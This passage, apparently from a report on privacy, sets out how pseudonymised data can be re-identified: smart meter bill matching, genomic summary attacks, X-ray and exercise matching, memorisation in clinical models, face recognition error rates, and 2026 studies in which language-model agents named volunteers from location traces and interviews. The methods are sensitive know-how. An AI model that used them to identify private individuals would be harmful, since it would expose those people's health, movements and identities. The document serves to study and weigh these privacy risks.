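The joined weeks of readings still have no name attached, but a monthly bill can supply one because it states the customer's name and total use. The attacker adds up the readings in each rebuilt month and looks for a total that matches the bill. Cretu and colleagues cite earlier work that matched monthly totals to detailed records almost perfectly in unaltered data. A correct match gives the attacker a month of hourly readings for a named customer.

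The attacker needs the recoded file, which must include the target and cover the whole billing period. They also need other homes' readings to train the model, and the target's bill, which a landlord, a former partner or a price-comparison company might have.

The billing dates are a practical obstacle. Ana's bill for March 2026 runs from Sunday 1 March to Tuesday 31 March. If the codes change every Monday, that month falls under six codes and takes five joins, and the chance of getting all five right is 0.545 to the fifth power, or 4.8%. The attacker could join only the four full weeks and estimate the other three days, but the total would no longer be exact. Cretu and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut, estimating the month from three weeks, but don't test it.

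Matching a home to its bill also depends on how precisely the bill states usage. Suppose a bill rounds to the nearest kilowatt-hour and most homes use between 100 and 900 kWh a month. The 5,139 homes would then share about 800 possible totals, or about six homes to each. Some wrongly joined months will also match the bill's total by chance. A gas figure on the same bill would separate most of these candidates without further joins.

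Someone with a few exact readings does not need the bill. If the shared file has half-hourly readings, a former partner who kept a screenshot of one evening's half-hourly use could probably find Ana's record for that week. They could then use the fingerprint to look for her records from the weeks before and after, adding seven days of data with each correct match.

### Moves, gaps and shared homes

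In some ways, linking homes was easier in the experiment than it would be in a real attack. All the homes came from one supplier, and the correct match was always in the file. The main tests used consecutive weeks, and accuracy fell when the researchers widened the gap. It dropped steeply after four weeks, which they thought an outside event might explain. They also replaced missing readings with zeros, which worked better than filling in averages. This could mean that the model recognised some homes partly by their faulty meters. An attacker would benefit from that just as much, but such links would depend on the faults continuing and would be weaker evidence of how distinctive people's habits are.

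Cretu and colleagues treat whoever lives at a property as one user and don't report separately on homes whose residents changed. If Ana moves out, her old meter keeps recording. The next tenant's habits should stop the attacker from linking the new readings to the old ones, but the heating and fridge may be similar enough for the attacker to link them anyway and mistake the new tenant's routine for Ana's. The experiment doesn't test whether an attacker could follow Ana to her new home, where her habits would have to be recognizable despite different appliances.

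Ana lives alone, so the readings from her home reflect her own activity. In a shared house, the bill is in one person's name, but the readings combine everyone's activity. An attacker might learn that somebody there gets up at five or stays home all day and assume it is the person on the bill, when it is a lodger or a teenage son.

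## Experiments on health data

Electricity readings can show that Ana's home is quiet three mornings a week, but her hospital records give the reason. An attacker can try to identify the person behind a nameless medical record, or guess a known person's health from records kept for other purposes. Researchers have matched genetic averages, exercise records and X-rays to individuals, but only when they already had similar data about the person. Models trained on coded hospital records have leaked little so far, and most guesses about health from other data are weak.

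### One genome in a study's averages

Researchers look for genetic causes of a disease by comparing patients with other people at hundreds of thousands of places in the genome where a single letter commonly varies. For each place, they often publish the share of the patients' copies that carry a particular letter. Many geneticists assumed that nobody could pick out one patient from these averages.

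People have two copies of most of the genome, so Ana's own share at any place is 0, ½ or 1. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, compare a person's share with the study's average (M) and with the average of a reference group of similar ancestry (P):

D = |Ana − P| − |Ana − M|

D is positive when Ana is closer to the study than to the reference group. At a single place, this means almost nothing. Suppose that 30% of copies in the population carry the letter and the study has 100 patients. If Ana is one of them, her data moves the study's average towards her own value by about 0.003, while chance differences in who else joined move it by about 0.03 in either direction. But her effect always raises D, while the chance effects tend to cancel out. Over 50,000 unrelated places, her effect adds up to about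 150 and the chance effects to about 7. In a study of 1,000 patients, the totals are about 15 and 2.3, which is still a clear signal.

Homer and colleagues tested the method on laboratory mixtures of DNA from known people, measured with commercial genetic chips. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they detected everyone, including those who had supplied only one or two thousandths of the DNA, with no false alarms. In simulations, 50,000 places in the genome were enough to detect one person among 1,000. A parent's genome could also reveal that a son or daughter was in a mixture of two people.

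They inferred the risk to published tables from the mixtures. The review *Anonymization* describes their work as an attack on a public genetic study, but they didn't attack any study's published table. The inference is reasonable, because measurement errors made the mixtures harder to analyse than a table would be. The attacker needs Ana's genome, though, and learns only that she took part. If everyone in the study has the same disease, that reveals that she has it too.

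A newer attack weakens the first requirement. A genetic beacon is an online service that tells users whether anyone in a collection carries a given variant. *Beacon Reconstruction Attack* describes how to rebuild people's genomes from a beacon that isn't tied to a sensitive trait, then use them to test whether the same people are in a second beacon for a particular condition. The attacker must still work out which rebuilt genome is Ana's, perhaps from her eye and hair colour. The test beacon held only 50 people, and larger ones should be harder to attack.

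The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, responded to the 2008 findings by taking genetic summary results off open access and requiring researchers to apply to see them. Green (2018) announced in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* that NIH was reopening the results of most studies. Journals had continued to publish such results, and NIH knew of nobody who had used them to identify a participant except to demonstrate that it was possible. NIH therefore judged the risk to be low, although nobody had shown that the attack fails. It kept extra protection for studies of isolated communities and of rare or stigmatised traits.

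NIH (2025) proposed controlled access for genomic data and for locations precise to within a kilometre in a draft policy, but said that genetic summary results typically should not need it. The policy was still a draft in April 2026, when NIH released its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026).

### Matching exercise records

Suppose Ana's hospital runs an exercise programme and shares the results without names. Her employer runs its own programme, so it has her name, personal details and step counts, and could use them to look for her in the hospital's file. Na, Yang and colleagues (2018) simulated this in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, using data on 14,451 Americans who had worn a motion sensor on the hip for a week for a national health survey.

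The researchers added up each person's movement in 20-minute blocks. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the records from Monday to Wednesday. They then tested whether it could match each record from Thursday and Friday to the right person. The six personal details were age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and country of birth.

| What the attacker used (2003–2004 survey) | Adults matched | Children matched |
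|---|---|---|
| Movement only | 6% | 11% |
| Six personal details only | 81% | 62% |
| Movement and six personal details | 95% | 87% |

The 95% match rate in the study's summary depended mostly on personal details. With only age, sex and movement data, the classifier matched 32% of adults. Movement data alone was still far better than guessing, which would be right about 0.02% of the time, and adding it to the six personal details removed nearly three quarters of the errors.

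Each survey had fewer than 5,000 adults, about as many people as a medium-sized employer. In a city of a million, many more people would share Ana's six details, so accuracy would be lower. Both halves of each record also came from the same sensor in the same week. Na and colleagues ran another test in which a fifth of the people in each half did not appear in the other. Accuracy fell only to 90.5%, but they expected it to drop substantially with less overlap. The matches identified survey record numbers, not names, so an attacker would also need a named file like the employer's.

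Less detailed movement data gave only modest protection. With only one movement total for each day, the classifier still matched 87% of adults, six percentage points more than with personal details alone.

### Two X-rays of the same chest

Chest X-rays can be matched to the same patient even without accompanying personal details. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues tested this in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification* (2022), using a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. The publisher had replaced names with numbers and covered personal details in the images with black boxes. The researchers trained a neural network on 800,000 pairs of images to judge whether both showed the same person, which was true of half the pairs.

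On 100,000 new image pairs, the network had an AUC of 0.994 and was right 95.6% of the time. It recognised 86% of same-patient pairs taken 12 years apart, and new diseases barely affected its performance. Maps of the image areas that influenced the network highlighted anatomy such as the ribs and the outline of the lungs, which redaction boxes do not cover.

Half of the test pairs were true matches, but an attacker would face a much smaller share. The network wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different people. If someone used it to compare Ana's X-ray with all 112,120 images, four of which were hers, it would match nearly all of hers and about 2,000 images of strangers.

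Ranking the images works much better. Packhäuser and colleagues trained a second network to give each image an embedding and looked for its nearest neighbour among 25,596 images. The nearest one came from the same patient 99.6% of the time. Without further training, the figure was 94% on images from a Californian hospital and 88% on a mixed collection of COVID-19 scans. There is always a nearest image, even if the target isn't in the collection, so an attacker would also need a similarity cut-off.

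The attacker must already have a chest X-ray of a named person, perhaps from a stolen disc or a leak. A match would then reveal the diagnoses listed with the public images. With an unnamed X-ray, the attacker could still link a patient's records across several collections and might gather enough clues to identify the patient.

### Models trained on patient records

Hospitals can share a model trained on their records instead of the records themselves. One common kind treats a patient's history as a sequence of coded events, such as diagnoses, drugs and test results, and predicts the next event. It is hard to test whether such a model has memorised patients' records, because it may make a correct prediction from general medical patterns, such as the link between insulin prescriptions and diabetes.

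In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) gave a model parts of its training records, without the codes for a sensitive condition, and checked whether it predicted the condition. One record described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had come to an emergency department. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations of that record. The researchers flagged this as possible memorisation because they saw no relevant clue in the record, but falls at that age could be a clue. Their membership test found no significant difference between the scores of people in the training data and people outside it.

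*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing training patients with similar patients the model had never seen. The team trained its model on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, the same public collection of hospital records that Tonekaboni's team used. Given part of a record, the model continued it correctly only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often for training patients. For patients with depression, it produced that diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations if they were in the training data and 16.8% if they weren't.

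In the study's most sensitive test, the researchers added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record, so that medical knowledge could not help predict it. They then trained another copy of the model and tested whether it could recover the label from the rest of the record. The AUC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for others, so the model had memorised a little. A model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000. A small clinic that trains its own model for too long may therefore expose its patients much more than a large hospital network would.

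Free text seems riskier than codes. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, adapted general language models to diagnose disease using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals. The models reproduced 3,192 pieces of information that American health privacy law protects. The law covers dates and places as well as names, so this total doesn't show how many patients someone could identify. When the researchers read 200 outputs, they found 98 more cases of possibly sensitive content, such as family relationships and treatment details. The models memorised more when they were larger and when the prompt was longer, so the greatest danger is from someone who already has part of a patient's notes.

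### A clinic visit and a guess about an illness

An attacker can see Ana's hospital visits in her fare records and only has to work out the reason for them. Suppose 1,000 of the city's million residents are on dialysis, 200 of these patients take the tram on a schedule like Ana's, and 100 cleaners and volunteers follow the same schedule. Two thirds of the people with this pattern are then dialysis patients, compared with 0.1% of the city. Buying blood sugar test strips also points directly to a treatment, though perhaps a relative's.

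An attacker can make only a statistical guess about illness from step counts, sleep and grocery shopping. These data contain no record of treatment, so the attacker relies on ill people behaving differently on average. The differences are often small, and many healthy people have the same habits.

Tonekaboni and colleagues' tests give some idea of how much medical information can improve a prediction. Their model did little better than chance when it had only a patient's age, which is not medical data, and did better with the first 50 codes in the patient's record. The last two columns below cover patients whom the model flagged because the condition appeared in more than 30% of its continuations.

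| Condition | Share of patients with it | AUC, age only | AUC, first 50 codes | Flagged patients who had it | Patients with it whom the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 5% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 41% | 2% |
| Substance abuse | 7% | 0.62 | 0.75 | 58% | 8% |
| Mental illness | 6% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 72% | 11% |

With age alone, the model flagged nobody. With 50 medical codes, most of its flags were right, but it missed 89% of the patients who had a mental illness. These patients were also in the training data, so memorisation may have helped a little. Shopping or step records would have to be more revealing than the 50 codes to do better.

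The base rate matters even more outside a hospital. Suppose a classifier uses phone locations to detect depression, catches 70% of people who have it and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. It would be 75% accurate in a test on equal numbers of depressed and healthy volunteers. In a city where 6% of people are depressed, 18% of the people it flags would be depressed. That is three times the base rate, which may be enough for an advertiser, but an employer who acted on the flags would be wrong about more than four in five of those people.

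The two kinds of inference also require different protections. A transport authority can hide clinic visits by removing stops near clinics from a shared file or merging them with busier stops, but this does little to prevent guesses based on how often someone leaves home.

### The custodians' reply

Organisations that hold health data often reply that successful attacks are rare and that researchers carry out most of them. The main evidence is *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011), which found 14 attacks that had actually re-identified people. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14, and six of the 14 involved health data.

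Only one of the six attacks targeted data that met Safe Harbor, an American legal standard for removing identifying details. The standard requires removing 18 kinds of information, including names, full dates and most postcodes. The attackers correctly identified two of 15,000 patients, or 0.013%. In a file on a million people, the same rate would expose about 130, though an estimate based on two successes could easily be several times too high or too low.

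Across the health attacks, the average success rate was 34%, with a margin of error from 0% to 74%. Small studies dominate this average, such as one that identified 18 of 20 patients. Pooling the records from the five health attacks with a known total gives about 0.3%, but that figure is no more reliable, because the largest file held 135,000 patients and the attacker was looking for only one of them, the governor of Massachusetts. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge whether removing identifying details works.

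Their argument separates two chances:

risk = chance that someone tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

Laboratory experiments measure whether re-identification can succeed, but not how often anyone attempts it. The small number of known attacks is only weak evidence that attempts are rare, because someone who re-identifies patients for gain has reason to keep quiet. El Emam and colleagues mention an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry. In a 2015 correction, they disclosed that El Emam had founded a company called Privacy Analytics and that all four had done paid consulting on de-identification. These interests don't invalidate their count of known attacks, which anyone can check against the papers they list.

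Later work has strengthened parts of both cases. Na and colleagues used no information that Safe Harbor prohibits, and Packhäuser and colleagues used images that the publisher had already cleaned. Neither team identified patients by name, so their studies wouldn't have met the review's criteria. Researchers did re-identify people in a release of Australian health billing records. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* draws on a search for attacks up to November 2024. It excludes images and sensor signals as too complex, so its risk scores don't cover X-rays.

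The custodians' case is strongest for data that stays in a controlled system. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* notes that the academic literature describes no new attack that works when only approved researchers have access to the data and nobody can bring in a second dataset to match against it. *A decade of research on genetic privacy* describes the current risk in well-run genetic databases as not significant but "non-trivial". It cites an American programme that made locations less precise and randomised collection dates for 329,084 people before giving researchers access.

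These controls don't protect files that anyone can download, where no one can check whether a user has a second dataset. Counts of re-identifications also exclude cases in which officials obtain records with the names attached, as American immigration authorities have done with health-programme data.

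## Experiments on camera images

Fare gates, meters and hospitals record Ana when she uses their services, while cameras record her whenever she walks past. Software must turn the camera images into searchable records. Face recognition is now very accurate on good photographs, and much better than it used to be on video of people who aren't posing. Matching people by clothing or cars by appearance can fill some of the gaps between clear views. But when a system searches a large crowd for a few people, even a small error rate can make most of its alerts wrong.

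### From a picture to a row

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from companies around the world. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes the steps these systems share. The software finds a face in the image and aligns it, and a neural network turns it into an embedding. The system then compares two embeddings to get a similarity score, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold its owner has chosen. The score isn't a probability, and each developer uses its own scale.

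In video, Ana appears in dozens of frames as she walks past, so the software follows her from frame to frame and can keep the clearest view. It then stores the embedding with the camera's location and the time. Someone who later submits a photograph of Ana gets back every stored sighting that scores above the threshold. A live system instead compares each passer-by with a stored list of faces, called a gallery or, in policing, a watchlist.

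A larger gallery gives a stranger more chances to match someone. If f is the chance that two different people's faces match, and the gallery holds N people, then

chance of a false alert = 1 − (1 − f)^N

The chance of a false alert is roughly N × f when it is small. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against 500 known cheats. With f at one in a million, each visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false alert, so the casino gets about five a day. If the gallery held all million residents of Ana's city, a stranger would match at least one of them 63% of the time. Some algorithms keep the rate of false alerts roughly constant as the gallery grows, so they don't follow this formula.

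### Photographs and video

With good photographs, the best face recognition systems rarely miss a match. In NIST's search test, one NEC algorithm missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Ordinary products are nearly as accurate. One algorithm that ranked 112th among more than 350 at comparing pairs of border photographs missed 1.08% of true matches with its threshold set to allow one false match in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1*.

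Grother also added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people. In 2026, algorithms ranked it first when he searched with later photographs, including one from 2014 that showed his face in full profile. Searches with a few of his other photographs failed. The test shows that such matches are possible, but it covers only one man's face, so it can't show how often they occur.

In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) tested 31 face recognition algorithms from 11 developers on video of people who were moving and often not looking at the camera. The table compares the lowest miss rate in each scene with the lowest from NIST's 2015 test, at the same number of false matches.

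| Scene | People in gallery | False matches | Missed, 2015 | Missed, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| News and celebrity video | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The improvement is large, but the scenes were easier than those on many streets. Fifty actors walked through the concourse past ten professional cameras, and 80 took part in the public space test. The celebrity videos were hardest because faces were often turned away and the gallery pictures were also uncontrolled. In a separate test with long lenses and cooperative volunteers, recognition worked at 300 metres but was much worse from 650 metres.

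Poor images can also cause false matches. Grother shows that an algorithm can give two different people's faces a high similarity score when one of the images is only 32 by 24 pixels. Turning the head away from the camera increases both false matches and missed matches. If an operator sets the threshold using passport photographs, the system may therefore produce more false alerts on the street than expected.

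### Who gets the false matches

Error rates also differ between groups of people. According to Grother, one algorithm from 2023, using the same threshold for both groups, matched two strangers with a probability of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Some algorithms submitted by Chinese developers have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that training data matters.

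NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that missed matches depend heavily on the picture, so poor lighting of dark skin or a camera set at the wrong height can cause them. It also reports that false match rates differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent, perhaps because the training images included too few people from some groups. Better cameras would therefore reduce missed matches but not remove the differences in false match rates.

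The gallery's make-up also affects false alert rates. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports that, in searches of a gallery of about 350,000 people, one algorithm produced false alerts about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If most false matches are between women from the same region, adjusting for these numbers gives ratios of about 60 and 50. The algorithm would then be almost as bad at telling West African women apart as East Asian women, and most of the gap between their false alert rates would come from the smaller number of West African women in the gallery.

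A police watchlist can create the same effect. If one group is overrepresented on the list, its members are more likely to be falsely matched as they walk past, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. These measurements come from posed photographs, so the size of the gaps on street cameras is less certain. None of the 18.27 million images in NIST's 2019 study of these differences came from video surveillance.

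### Clothes, gait and cars

A camera that doesn't capture Ana's face can still record her coat, bag and build. Person matching, which computer scientists call person re-identification, links images of the same body from different cameras without needing a name. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) describes the usual test, in which researchers crop each image to a single person, take one image as the query and search the rest, counting only matches from other cameras.

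A model in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) ranked the right person first in 96.5% of searches on Market1501, a standard benchmark, and 86.8% on the harder MSMT17. These scores overstate how well the method would track people, because the benchmark images always include the right person. If a system got each handover between cameras right 86.8% of the time, it would follow Ana through four handovers 57% of the time. Knowing the walking time between cameras would improve this by ruling out most strangers.

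The larger weakness is that the models can lose track of Ana when she changes her clothes. Researchers now test models on people in different outfits, and *MSP-ReID* (2026) also tries to handle new hairstyles. For now, a clear view of the face works much better for linking sightings from different days.

Gait recognition tries to identify people by how they walk. A typical system separates the walker from the background, turns the sequence of silhouettes into an embedding and compares it with others. This can work when the face is too small or turned away, but a heavy bag, a long coat or an injury changes the silhouette. NIST's 2024 video test did not cover gait or clothing, so its face results don't show how well gait recognition would work across a city.

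Cars are easier to identify because most carry a readable number plate. But Britain's police network takes in over 100 million plate reads a day, so if 1% were wrong, it would store over a million misreads daily. When a camera can't read the plate, software can identify the car by its appearance. Flock Safety calls this a "Vehicle Fingerprint", and Schneier (2026), in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, quotes a company presentation that lists decals, bumper stickers and racks among the searchable features.

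If 400,000 cars are registered in Ana's city and 1 in 500 is the same make, model and colour as her grey hatchback, 800 cars match. A roof rack found on 1 in 20 of them reduces the number to 40, and a distinctive sticker might leave only hers. Without such a feature, the camera can identify the type of car but not the driver.

### Blurring

Publishers of street images often blur faces, which leaves clothing visible. Even blurring the whole body may not prevent a person from being matched across images. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) altered the Market1501 images in several ways and ran a standard person-matching model on them. After blurring, the model still put the right person first in 21.6% of searches. The researchers noticed that the model relied heavily on colour, which blurring largely preserves, and that even a slight change of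 colour could cause it to make mistakes.

Replacing a face with a different, computer-generated one removes more identifying information. *Facial Identity Anonymization via Intrinsic and Extrinsic Attention Distraction* (2024) compared several replacement methods on two public collections of photographs. For most of them, a face recognition system matched 0.0% of the new faces to the originals. About 30 people also tried to match the faces. They did worst with a method that badly distorted the image, so strong protection can make a picture unusable.

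These tests measure what existing software can do with altered images, which is less than a determined attacker could do. Someone who knows how a publisher blurred its images can blur named photographs in the same way and train a model to identify people from the blurred versions. A face reduced to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares still holds 64 brightness values, and 20 bits are enough to tell a million people apart. Much of the information in those values reflects lighting and pose, but a face that people can't recognise may still be identifiable by software.

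Video is harder to protect because the software has to find every face in every frame. If it finds Ana's face 99% of the time, and the frames are independent, there is a 63% chance that it misses her at least once in 100 frames, or four seconds of video. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the true chance is probably lower, but an attacker needs only one clear frame. Some of the methods for surveillance video covered by *Face De-identification* (2024) are also designed to be reversible, so someone with the right key can restore the original face.

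### Looking for a few people in a crowd

Suppose a city's cameras scan a million faces a day, and 100 of them belong to people on a police watchlist. If the system recognises 90% of these and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, it produces 90 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 47% of alerts are right.

| Wanted people among a million faces | False alerts per face | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
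|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 1 in 300,000 | 90 | 3 | 96% |
| 1 | 1 in 300,000 | 0.9 | 3 | 21% |

The last two rows use roughly the false-alert rate reported by London's Metropolitan Police. Its cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and produced ten false alerts. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), published by the force, reports that the deployments led to 962 arrests over the same period. Its later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year. If the arrests followed correct alerts, about 99% of the alerts were correct.

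In a trial at some of London's busiest railway stations, British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The group calls these figures "laughable". The false alert rate was almost the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but at the Metropolitan Police's arrest rate, scanning that many faces would have led to about 100 arrests. Either very few people on the watchlist used those stations during the trial, or the software missed them.

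Alert counts from the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police cannot show how many wanted people the cameras miss, because nobody knows who walked past unrecognised. Measuring that requires a test with known people in the crowd. Both forces have tested their systems with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute.

Police respond to concerns about false alerts by saying that officers check them before acting. Of the ten people the system wrongly flagged, officers did not stop four and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. The force made no arrests because of false alerts. This is good evidence that review limited the harm in London, where officers stand near the cameras and had few false alerts to check. If there were 100 false alerts a day, officers would have less time to check each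 one.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the share of Black people among the faces scanned. If half were Black, at least eight of ten false alerts would fall on Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If a quarter were, this would happen about once in 2,400 times. The force's claim is plausible only if Black people made up around half of the crowd or more. The makeup of the watchlist, rather than the software, could also explain an imbalance.

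Some systems have weaker review. New Orleans passed rules in 2022 that required trained examiners at a state facility to oversee police face searches. But The Marshall Project (2025) describes a nonprofit, Project NOLA, whose separate network of 200 face recognition cameras on private property sent alerts straight to an app on officers' phones. The city wrote its rules on the assumption that police would do the searching themselves.

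### What a series of sightings adds

A single sighting places Ana on one street at one moment. A system that stores her face embedding from every camera can build a record of her movements much like her fare card's, and she can't replace her face as she can a card.

Her routine is the easiest thing to work out. If cameras near the hospital record her at about seven and again around noon every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the pattern suggests dialysis, as her taps did. The first and last sightings of the day, usually at the same few cameras, indicate her home area. Both inferences can work even if some matches are wrong. If one sighting in ten is of somebody else, and the errors are scattered around the city, her usual places will still stand out. The software can also discard impossible journeys, such as two sightings 10 km apart within five minutes.

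Errors caused by resemblance are more persistent. A sister or neighbour who looks like Ana may be mistaken for her every day at the same camera, and the matches will look like Ana's habit. Similarly, someone who resembles a wanted person on a watchlist may set off an alert each time they walk to work.

Identifying companions takes more care, because commuters catch the same trams and many strangers will pass a station camera in the same minute as Ana all week. Suppose 20,000 people pass the camera each day, 60 of them in her minute. If those 60 were a random selection each day, the chance that at least one stranger would share her minute on three days out of ten would be about 6%, so a person who did so would probably be a companion. Since commuters are not a random selection, seeing two people together at the hospital on Monday and at a market on Saturday is much better evidence than repeated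 sightings at the station. Schneier notes that Flock lets officers look for vehicles that they believe are travelling together, and that the US National Security Agency used phone locations to find phones that were often near each other.

A series of sightings also makes it easier to attach a name. If one sighting matches a captioned photograph, the name applies to all of them. Even without a photograph, an attacker can use the places and times of a few sightings to search a pseudonymised travel or phone file.

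## Experiments with AI agents that search for names

An attacker who has linked a face to a month of sightings, or a meter to a year of readings, still doesn't have a name. Finding one usually requires searching outside the dataset, in directories, staff lists and news reports, which used to be slow and often failed. In 2026 several research teams used language model agents for this search, and the agents named between a quarter and two thirds of the people in most tests. Only one team found real names starting from location data alone.

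### A telephone directory and 172 drivers

Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, tried the same task with the tools available at the time. He lent GPS trackers to colleagues at Microsoft and their families, who kept them in their cars for at least two weeks. His software guessed where each driver lived, for example from the last stop before 3 a.m., and then looked up the nearest entry in an online telephone directory. The best versions correctly named nine of the 172 drivers, or 5%.

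The software's guesses about where drivers lived were typically off by about 60 metres, a distance that covers several houses on many streets. The mapping service also often turned a correct position into the wrong house number. As a result, the software found the right address for at most 22 drivers. Even when Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses, the directory listed only 33% of them under the drivers' own names. It had no entry for 43% and gave someone else's name for 11%. The other 13% were in buildings with several homes.

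An attacker also wouldn't have known which nine names were right. The software took the nearest listing whether or not it belonged to the driver, so someone would have had to check the results one by one. Krumm noted that an attacker with few targets could watch a neighbourhood in person, but nobody would do that for 172 strangers.

Even this crude attack kept finding some correct addresses until Krumm deleted every point within 2 km of a driver's home, or moved every point to the nearest corner of a 5 km grid. Deleting points near home would do little harm to a traffic study, but moving them to a grid that coarse would make one impossible.

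### Forty-three volunteers in Switzerland

Thees and colleagues replaced the directory lookup with agents that could search the public web. Their 43 volunteers gave their names and their home and work addresses, and agreed to let the team try to identify them. Software then generated three weeks of phone positions for each person, clustered around the real workplace during the day and the real home at other times. It also added invented leisure stops and the errors and gaps that real phones produce.

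The agents received the positions but no names. They could read public pages but could not contact anyone or use fake accounts. They first worked out the two addresses, then looked for a person who matched both. The system stopped whenever the evidence fell below a set standard.

The researchers also searched the web themselves and judged how far public information could identify each volunteer. The table compares their judgements with the agents' results.

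| Result of the manual search | Volunteers | Agents gave a name | Agents gave only a household | Agents gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 25 | 18, all right | 2, both right | 5 |
| A household | 2 | 0 | 2, both right | 0 |
| Neither | 16 | 1, wrong | 1, wrong | 14 |

The agents gave 19 names, and 18 were correct, a precision of 95%. Those 18 people were 42% of all the volunteers and 72% of those whom the manual search could name. These estimates are uncertain because there were so few volunteers. The results are compatible with a true identification rate of 28% to 57% and a true precision of 75% to 99%.

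Some of the failed searches came close. Finding the correct household gives an attacker at least a surname. In two of the five cases where the agents gave up, they had found the right name, but the system withheld it because the evidence was too thin.

### Apartment blocks

A phone's position can identify a building but rarely a flat. Of the 43 volunteers, 22 lived in buildings with more than one household. The system checked an official register for the number of homes at each address and used it to limit how specific its answer was. The search could lead to a name for a house with one home, but normally only to a household for a small block, and it could end at a large block.

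So residents of apartment blocks were protected partly by the data and partly by the caution that the researchers had built in, which an attacker could remove in exchange for more wrong names. A workplace can also reveal which resident the data describes. Suppose Ana's block has 60 other adults, and 1 in 100 of the city's workers has a job in the district where she teaches. On average, only 0.6 of her neighbours would work there too, so one public page linking a resident to the college might be enough to identify her. The manual search could name 25 of the 43 volunteers, and at least four of those 25 lived in shared buildings, since only 21 of the 43 had a building to themselves.

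### How much the agents added

Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with Krumm's 5%, but much of that gap may not be due to AI. Krumm used recordings of real drives and usually got the address wrong, whereas the Swiss positions clustered around the true home by design. With correct addresses, Krumm's directory alone could have named up to 33% of his drivers, and 19 of the 43 Swiss volunteers (44%) appeared in a public residential register. A plain lookup might have come close to 18 names, but the researchers didn't run one for comparison. The agents' clearest advantage is that they checked candidates against a workplace and usually stopped when they had no good answer, so an attacker could act on their list without checking every name.

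That advantage depends on who is in the file. The volunteers were a convenience sample, and 33 of the 43 appeared by name on a company website, where pensioners, children and many manual workers would not appear. If a manual search could name only 20% of the people in a file, and the agents' hit rate and error rate stayed the same, about 76% of the names they gave would be right instead of 95%. This is a rough estimate because the error rate is based on a single mistake.

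Other features of the design could push the result either way. Real traces are messier, which makes addresses harder to find, but they also show routines such as choir practice or a weekly visit to a relative. The simulated leisure stops were random, so they could only mislead the agents. Every volunteer lived in Switzerland, which has good public registers. The team ran the agents only once per person, so nobody knows how much the results vary between runs.

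### Interviews, forum posts and search histories

The other experiments started from text. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used agents to look for publications that matched the research that scientists described in the interviews. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used some of the same interviews, as well as posting histories from the technology forum Hacker News with names and links removed. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, used search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, used a language model to generate interviews from public facts about real people, so they knew who each interview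 was based on.

| Study | Starting record | People included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Released interview | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 matched to a publication |
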